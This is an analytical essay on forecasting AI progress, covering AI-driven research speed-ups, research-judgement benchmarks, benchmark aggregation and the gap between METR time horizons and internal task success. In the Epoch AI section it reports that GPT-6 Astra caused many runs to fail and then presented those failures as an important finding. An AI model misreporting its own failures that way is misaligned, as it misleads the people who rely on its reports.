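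Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, tripling the pace of progress through labour alone takes about 7.4 times the labour, but tripling labour is enough if experiment compute also triples. Barlark's summary of the argument, *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to experiment compute and 20% to other causes.

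METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not more compute for experiments. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from records of what it used. If each extra chip costs much more than the last, Anthropic would add fewer chips, and more of the credit would go to AI. According to Barlark, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling.

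A company can relieve a shortage of compute by spending more, at least for a while. Such a shortage is therefore a weaker reason to expect a slowdown than a bottleneck that nobody knows how to remove.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

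The 88% is a share of changes, not hours, so it doesn't show how severe the bottleneck is. Suppose all changes used to take equally long, and the other 12% now take no time. If the 88% still take as long as before, coding goes 1.14 times faster. If steering each of them takes a tenth of the time that writing it did, coding goes 11 times faster. The steady index is much better evidence than the 88% that AI had not yet sped up the company's progress.

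On 29 November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement runs on its own.

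The two accounts could both be right. Progress may have sped up after October, although six weeks is a short time for that. Or improvements may have become harder to find, so that AI is a major factor in the gains but only maintains the old pace. Releases could also come faster without capabilities growing faster. Until the company publishes newer measurements, the October report deserves more weight than the interview.

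Google DeepMind's result also does not refute METR's, because the companies use different indices and may use AI differently. Together, the results suggest that the effect of AI on AI R&D varies between companies, and that Anthropic's doubling is a poor guide to the whole field.

### Is research judgement improving too?

Many people expected humans to keep their advantage over AI longest in research judgement, often called "taste". *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* attributes this view to Anthropic, along with the claim that Claude already matches people at writing code and running experiments. *TastyBench* explains that taste affects the pace of research because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same amount of compute.

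*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill with eight open-ended problems in AI R&D, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model chooses what to try next. The same coding agent is used for every model, so that a model's own coding skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

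Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same rules, with the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40, it is twice as efficient as that expert.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

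Measured against the experts' final scores, the quality of models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. This is slower than the 3-month trend, probably because scores level off late in an attempt. A model that chooses experiments slightly better can then reach the expert's final score many hours sooner without ending far above it. The 3-month trend is the relevant one for saving compute, but the slower trend matters more for forecasting when AI will find much better methods.

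*TasteVal* also leaves out a large part of research judgement. The problems are supplied, so the models never have to choose what is worth studying. Scoring is quick and clear, and the work runs on a single chip, a tiny fraction of the computing power that leading companies use. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for a firm result, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method.

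None of the 540 official model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one not already in the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test may be too short, or its problems too conventional, to reward invention. Handling noise was a clearer weakness. The best experts checked how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

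Other parts of judgement are improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, but on the current trend they won't close 90% of it until October 2030. For choosing between research proposals, even the correct answers are uncertain. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time.

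Judgement can also be partly replaced. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18 and so includes 1, which would mean no gain, so the improvement may not be real. If it is, a company short of chips for experiments could spend more on having models think about which experiments to run.

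### How long a bottleneck lasts

Staff at the company feel 12 times faster, but the company progresses only twice as fast. This gap is good evidence for people who expect bottlenecks to slow the overall trend. As AI takes over more of the coding, choosing ideas and running experiments take up a larger share of the time, so further gains in coding help less. A top-down forecaster who extends a trend in coding ability straight to the pace of research would miss this effect.

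The opposing argument is that a real bottleneck today can be gone in two years. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who says they are "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute. On *TasteVal*, the best experts needed only an estimated 7% of the compute used by OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, to match its final score. Experimental design was a human strength at the time, but Opus 5.5 overtook the experts in 2026.

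Expert expectations have also moved quickly. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked four times faster. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though 1.3 is at the edge of what METR considers plausible.

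A bottleneck argument therefore needs an estimate of how fast the bottleneck itself is improving. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a job ten times faster than before, and the last tenth is judgement that still goes at human speed, for an overall speed-up of 5.3. The table shows what happens after a year if only the judgement gets faster:

| Time for judgement to double in speed | Speed-up of the whole job after one year |
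|---|---|
| Never | 5.3 |
| 14 months | 6.9 |
| 5 months | 9.2 |
| 3 months | 10.4 |

At the fastest rate of progress, judgement has almost stopped limiting the job by the end of the year, and the other nine tenths of the work limits it again. *TasteVal* provides a rate for designing experiments, based on less than a year of data since the trend changed. Nobody has a comparable rate for choosing which problems to work on, so a forecaster can identify that bottleneck but can't yet predict when it will end.

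## Why is an average easier to predict than its parts?

A forecaster who can't say when AI will master a particular task may still predict an average score over many tasks fairly well. Some tasks turn out harder than expected and others easier, so the errors partly cancel in the average. They cancel less when they have a common cause.

Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on *n* tasks with a typical error of σ on each, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then

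error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding tasks shrinks the second term under the root but leaves the first alone. With an illustrative σ of 18 points, the errors are:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Average of 23 tasks | Average of 230 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.07 | 6.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 13.0 points | 12.8 points |
| 1 | 18 points | 18 points |

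Even a correlation of 0.07 between tasks, which would be hard to notice in practice, raises the error in a 23-task average by more than half. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten times as many tasks makes almost no difference to the error.

The correlation in the formula is between forecast errors, not between scores. Two benchmarks can rise together for years without correlated errors if the forecaster predicted the common rise. Errors become correlated when something unforeseen moves all the tasks at once, as reasoning models did after September 2024. Averaging over more benchmarks would not have stopped the earlier ECI trend from falling far short of the actual scores.

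### Tests on trained models

In an early study, David Owen (2024) examined how benchmark scores change with compute. Ho and colleagues note that Owen found scores especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of their S-shaped rise.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, compared how well they could predict an average and single tasks. They trained small models, fitted curves to the results, and predicted how often a model with 6.9 billion parameters would answer wrongly. The small models together took about a twentieth of the large model's compute. They repeated the test with three sets of training data. The table gives each miss as a percentage of the true error rate, so predicting 40% wrong answers when the true rate is 50% counts as a 20% miss.

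| Training data | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (missing words) | OpenBookQA (science facts) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The gap is very large, probably partly due to luck. The twelve single-task misses have a typical size (root mean square) of about 37%. If all 17 tasks had independent errors that large, the formula would give a miss of about 9% for the average, well above all three results. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the small models out of one fit, the miss on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. So the test supports the claim that averages are easier to predict, but it doesn't show that anyone can expect to predict one to within a fraction of a percent.

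Single tasks look much more predictable in a later test by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted each benchmark with

−ln Q = A / F^α

where *Q* is accuracy after an adjustment for lucky guesses, *F* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for that benchmark. Suppose ten times the compute halves −ln *Q*. Each tenfold increase then replaces accuracy with its own square root, so a model family goes from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. That is an S-curve with only two constants to estimate.

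The researchers fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the performance of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They also tried the indirect method that Gadre and colleagues had used, which predicts training loss (how badly a model predicts text) from compute, and then accuracy from loss. Its relative errors were more than three times as large, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. Some of the very large single-task errors in the earlier test may therefore come from the method rather than the tasks.

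But these conditions were favourable, because every model had the same design and training data, and the fits left out results within 5 points of random guessing. Leading developers change their designs and training data between models, and the tasks people most want to forecast are often those where AI still fails.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data, including those outside the 17-task average. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, fluctuated, or rose suddenly. The 39% depends on the experimental set-up, though. One benchmark of common-sense questions had an irregular trend in these data but a smooth one in another group's experiments. Another seemed to have no trend in the second group's data only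 because those models were too similar.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks because at least one small model already scored 10 points above chance on them. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it excludes tasks that haven't started to improve. Adding those tasks back might not make the average harder to predict, since a score stuck at chance contributes a constant. The average would then be predictable but contain no information about when the stuck tasks will start to improve.

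### Why a single score can jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply.

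One of their examples shows how bottom-up forecasters can go wrong. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed training a different kind of model. Their explanation was plausible, but scale alone turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and no such change.

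In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the scoring method. If an answer gets credit only when every step is right, the chances of getting each step right multiply, as in the ten-step project described earlier. The table shows what happens if each new model halves the chance of an error at each step.

| Model | Each step right | 10-step answer right | 30-step answer right |
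|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 78% | 47% |

Someone who sees only the last column would find no trend to extrapolate from the first two models, even though the underlying skill improves steadily throughout. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps could be real.

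Wei and colleagues had already conceded that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six of their tasks, small models were assigning more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, and they noted that scores also jump on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps whose probabilities multiply.

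Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so it gets a high score for matching characters, but its answer is off by 7,000.

The strongest evidence that some jumps are real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, they measured the probability that models gave to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. That probability still stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, and then began to climb. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes from the later literature that careful choice of metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

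The dispute matters to forecasters mostly because it affects what they should measure. Someone who can see step-by-step accuracy may be able to predict a jump that the final score conceals. But whatever its cause, the jump is real for a customer who needs all thirty steps right, because the second model in the table is useless to them and the fifth is quite useful.

An average smooths these jumps out. Suppose twenty tasks each go from 0 to 100% in one step, at random times over five years. No single task's score can be extrapolated, but the average rises by 20 points a year, give or take about 9. If one new training method set off ten of the jumps in the same month, the average would jump too.

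### One factor behind many benchmarks

Averages are also informative because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order.

Statisticians measure this common factor by how much of the variation in scores a single number per model can reproduce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) puts it at about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The newest figure, 79%, comes from Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The rising figures don't mean that the common factor is getting stronger. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores and included vision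 tests, whereas Zhu used only complete records and left out the one benchmark with images.

The second factor in Epoch AI's analysis is weaker and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

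The main factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance in every area, so improving it raises all the scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, though they might spend heavily in either.

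In the deep world, a rising average is good evidence about tasks that nobody has tested or trained for, while in the contingent world it mostly predicts performance on the tasks that developers choose to pay for. Forecasters therefore need to know which world they are in.

Existing scores can't settle this, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval on that drop includes zero, but the drop was larger, at 24 percentage points, when Zhu counted each base model only once.

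The common factor is still useful for prediction. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict METR's time horizons for models held out of the fit, and it explained 85% of the variation. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the mean, even though it tests software engineering. However, Zhu's results suggest that a single number misses a little information. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a held-out benchmark of professional or agentic work, while three factors explained 81%, though this advantage disappeared with a different kind of statistical model.

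### What a predictable average leaves out

Even an accurate forecast of the average may not answer the question someone is asking. Suppose a job needs five tasks, and a forecaster expects AI to master each in 2029, with independent errors of about two years. The average of the five dates will probably fall within a year of 2029. But the job requires all five tasks, so it depends on the latest date, which on average comes 2.3 years after the forecast, in 2031.

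The scale is also partly a choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on an index need not be equal steps in ability, because the statistical model behind the index sets the intervals. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 index units a year corresponds to a 7.6-fold annual rise in time horizons. The same progress is a straight line when plotted as index units and an exponential curve when plotted as time horizons, so a straight trend doesn't show that ability grows steadily.

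The benchmarks in an average also change. If ten benchmarks average 70% and their publisher replaces one at 95% with a new one at 5%, the average drops to 61% even though no model has changed. The ECI avoids that drop by estimating each benchmark's difficulty, but the new benchmark may still test a different skill. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their index. Costa recommends that anyone revising a benchmark run a planned set of older models, from weak to strong, on both versions. Without those results, a forecaster can't easily tell whether AI or the test has changed.

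Finally, a forecast of an average doesn't cover tasks outside that average. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. Research judgement may soon be the bottleneck for Anthropic's staff, but improvement in it would hardly affect such an index.

### Totals or components?

Economists have debated for decades a similar choice between forecasting a total, such as national employment, directly and forecasting each industry and adding up the results. In 1960 Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches presented calculations suggesting that aggregation was not necessarily bad. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, quotes Robert Solow's remark that this ran against "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession", its belief in breaking things down.

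*Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models* explains that differences between the components favour forecasting them separately, while bad data and badly specified equations favour forecasting the total directly. Suppose a total of 100 consists of a part worth 90 that never grows and a part worth 10 that doubles every year. After one year the total is 110. Someone who extends that 10% growth predicts a total of 133 after three years. The true figure is 170, which a forecaster who tracked the parts would get exactly right. But if that forecaster had mistaken the doubling for a tripling, their forecast would be 360, and 133 would be much closer.

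Differences between components can be clear in real data. In *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) studied employment in forty British industries and firmly rejected the hypothesis that a single equation for the whole economy would do as well as separate equations for each industry.

AI abilities improve at very different rates, which favours forecasting each one separately, but for many of them the data are too poor to estimate a rate. Over a year or so, extrapolating the total is therefore the safer way to forecast an overall score. Over several years, a fast-growing part can come to dominate the total, or a slow one can hold back the whole job, and a forecaster who has only the total can't anticipate either.

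## Where do the two methods disagree today?

The largest measured disagreement is about how long a research task AI can finish alone. On METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At OpenAI, which makes the model, agents finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A forecaster who extends METR's trend will expect automated research much sooner than one who starts from OpenAI's records.

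### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

On 18 November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reported how often coding agents complete the work that its researchers give them. The main figures, as they appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are the shares of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
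|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate at least doubled in both bands in seven months. If the log-odds for the shorter band keep rising at the same rate, its success rate will reach 80% in about ten more months, in August 2027. This projection is based on only two data points, so it could easily be wrong by many months.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length bands in October. Length may explain some of that gap if the serving-code tasks are also much longer.

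OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report with almost the same title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Leaving them out probably makes the agents look more successful than they are, since the outcome is hardest to determine when the work depends on judgement. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

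The biggest caveat is that researchers choose what to delegate. They probably do the tasks they expect an agent to fail themselves, which raises the agents' success rate. But as they come to trust the agents, they delegate harder work, which lowers it. Suppose agents improve from 70% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of easy tasks falls from 80% to 40%. Overall success then falls from 58% to 50%, even though the agents improved on both kinds of task.

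Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI also found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the course of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By November some were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The true improvement since March may therefore be larger than the table suggests. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output, so the success rates provide very little evidence of how well AI would choose a research direction.

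The results also depend on what counts as help. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the intern can ask for guidance. But a forecaster could use the same agents to support either a very short horizon or a fairly long one.

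### Naam's comparison

Naam expressed the disagreement as a ratio. The numerator is a model's 80% time horizon, estimated from its ECI score using the historical relation between ECI and METR's results. The denominator is the 80% horizon on real tasks inside the company. For matched models, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam gives a second, larger pair of ratios for the best models as of 1 September. Their estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

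Twelve minutes sounds too short for agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but it is roughly what METR's kind of curve implies. Treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and fit the curve through them:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

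The 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predict. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 50% figures are more reliable, because the 80% figures require extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in these bands.

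The benchmark side can be checked without ECI. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter, as in METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which supports the ratio of 33. The ratio of 133 looks too high because it implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which would normally mean a 50% horizon above 100 hours, more than twice what METR reported for recent models.

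At 50% success, METR's 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes above. That is still a large gap, but using the 80% threshold instead roughly doubles it.

Naam answers three objections to the comparison.

**ECI might be the wrong measure.** This objection is fair, because ECI covers mathematics and much else besides software, but it explains little of the gap. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra's software score is only two points below its overall score. Ho and colleagues estimated that one ECI point changes the time horizon by about 17%, so using the software score would lower the ratio from 33 to about 24. Closing the gap would take an error of about 23 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

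**A lead by Anthropic can't explain the gap between benchmarks and real work**, because both figures are for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's agents may well do better on real work than OpenAI's. Naam has almost no data from inside Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. But to match the benchmark figure on real work, Anthropic would need to be about five doublings ahead of OpenAI, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Its public models have no such lead on the ECI.

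**Some delegated tasks might be impossible.** A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to make an idea work that never could. METR's tasks mostly have at least one successful human attempt behind them. This objection has much more force, because impossible tasks put a ceiling on the success rate and an 80% threshold is close to that ceiling. The table repeats the October calculation with the impossible tasks removed:

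| Share of delegated tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the delegated tasks were impossible, METR's horizons would be only about 6 or 7 times longer than OpenAI's at both thresholds. Thirty percent is probably too high for routine engineering, though perhaps not for research. Researchers could find out by doing a random sample of the tasks themselves and recording how often they succeed.

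METR's figures do overstate AI's usefulness, but 33 is a poor estimate of the factor. A factor of 5 to 20 seems more likely, which is still equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress at METR's current doubling time.

### Why real work is harder

Some of the remaining gap may come from how the two sides measure task length. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, a task it puts at 12 minutes could take 1 to 3.6 hours by METR's standard. That could account for a large part of the gap, but an agent that starts each task as a newcomer is still at a real disadvantage to colleagues who already know the code.

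#### Different kinds of task

Time horizons differ widely between fields. According to a note for METR, they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

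A factor of 40 to 100 equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If visual computer use improves as fast as software does, doubling every 3.6 months, it is 19 to 24 months behind. If it improves more slowly, the delay grows every year. A top-down forecaster can handle this by adding a delay to the software trend, but needs to know both today's gap and how fast visual computer use is improving.

Even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes, and the note has no explanation for the missing correlation.

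#### Passing the tests is not enough

In August 2025, METR published a small experiment on whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points, which is about the rate one would expect from its one-hour time horizon.

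METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions as if deciding whether to merge them into the project, and would not have merged any as they stood. Four had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

Zero out of four is weak evidence of how often passing solutions are good enough to merge. Even if half of them were, four in a row would be rejected about 6% of the time. The projects also had unusually strict standards, and the model is now old. METR estimated that a person could fix the four rejected solutions in 26 minutes on average, a third of the time the original work took. An agent can therefore save a lot of time even when it never finishes the job alone.

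The experiment illustrates a bias that benchmark makers find hard to avoid. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade. The METR note concludes that a benchmark will overstate real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones laboratories use for training, which is hard for a nonprofit to achieve.

#### Judgement

Kinniment and colleagues addressed the bias in November by adding tasks that a program can't easily grade. They asked models to design new AI tests, none of which METR's staff found useful, and to score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

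These results strongly support bottom-up forecasters on what AI can do now, but they don't measure how fast it is improving. "Useful to METR's staff" is a pass-or-fail standard, so a model could have become much better at designing tests and still score zero. Scoring each design on a scale, for both older and newer models, would show whether AI is approaching the standard or has stalled well below it.

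#### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has graded models this way on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. Graders used a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

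A model may meet 65% of the checklist by completing the easy items, so that score doesn't mean it has done 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

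The October test slightly understates AI's abilities because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task as soon as AI can do it, its average score can stay low while AI takes over more of the job.

In November, Hong tested newer models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on the ECI, so someone using it to choose between them would have missed this difference. If the round had five categories of task, as October's did, one category could account for the whole difference only if the models were 85 points apart on it, so Claude's lead is probably spread over several kinds of work.

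The ECI may still be useful for forecasting real work over time. A two-point difference in ECI between models is a small fraction of a year's progress, and the index may correctly predict that models a year from now will do much better on Epoch's tasks. It is much less useful for predicting which of two leading models will do better, or when either will reach 100%.

### 2027 or 2050?

The gap looks even wider in forecasts of dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Meanwhile, some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027.

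These forecasts refer to different milestones. AI research is one field, with plenty of data and many results that a computer can check. The survey's milestone covers every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single hard occupation can delay it. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to meet the survey's standard in each of 100 such occupations around 2035, with independent errors of about five years. AI would then meet it in the last occupation 12.5 years later on average, in 2047. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the delay would still be about nine years. A forecaster could therefore give a date in the 2040s for the survey's milestone and still expect AI to outperform people in most professions by 2035.

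The survey's medians also assume that the milestone arrives this century. If a respondent gives a 20% chance that it doesn't, their overall median is later than the date they gave. The respondents answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's study of Anthropic. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved by less than a year between spring and August, so a similar revision would close only a small part of a twenty-year gap.

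Different wording can't explain the whole disagreement, though. AI Futures Project also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That requires higher quality than the survey's milestone, though it allows a few exceptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the project's median forecast as July 2027. Someone who expects AI to match the best experts at nearly everything in 2027 can hardly expect the last few occupations to remain beyond AI's abilities until 2050.

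How much of this comes from method is easier to see when only one assumption changes. ronbodkin adapted AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. "Transfer" is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, and researchers can check it fairly quickly. "Validity" is knowing whether a better score means a better model for real uses, which is much harder to check. In AI Futures Project's model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but assumes only 0.5 for validity:

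| Annual improvement in validity (at the 2025 pace) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

Treating one difficult skill separately delays the date by 20 months, which is surprisingly little for a skill that improves six times more slowly. The delay is short because AI keeps speeding up the rest of the research, so each calendar year contains more progress than the last. The 0.5 is assumed rather than measured, and a lower value would presumably delay the date further.

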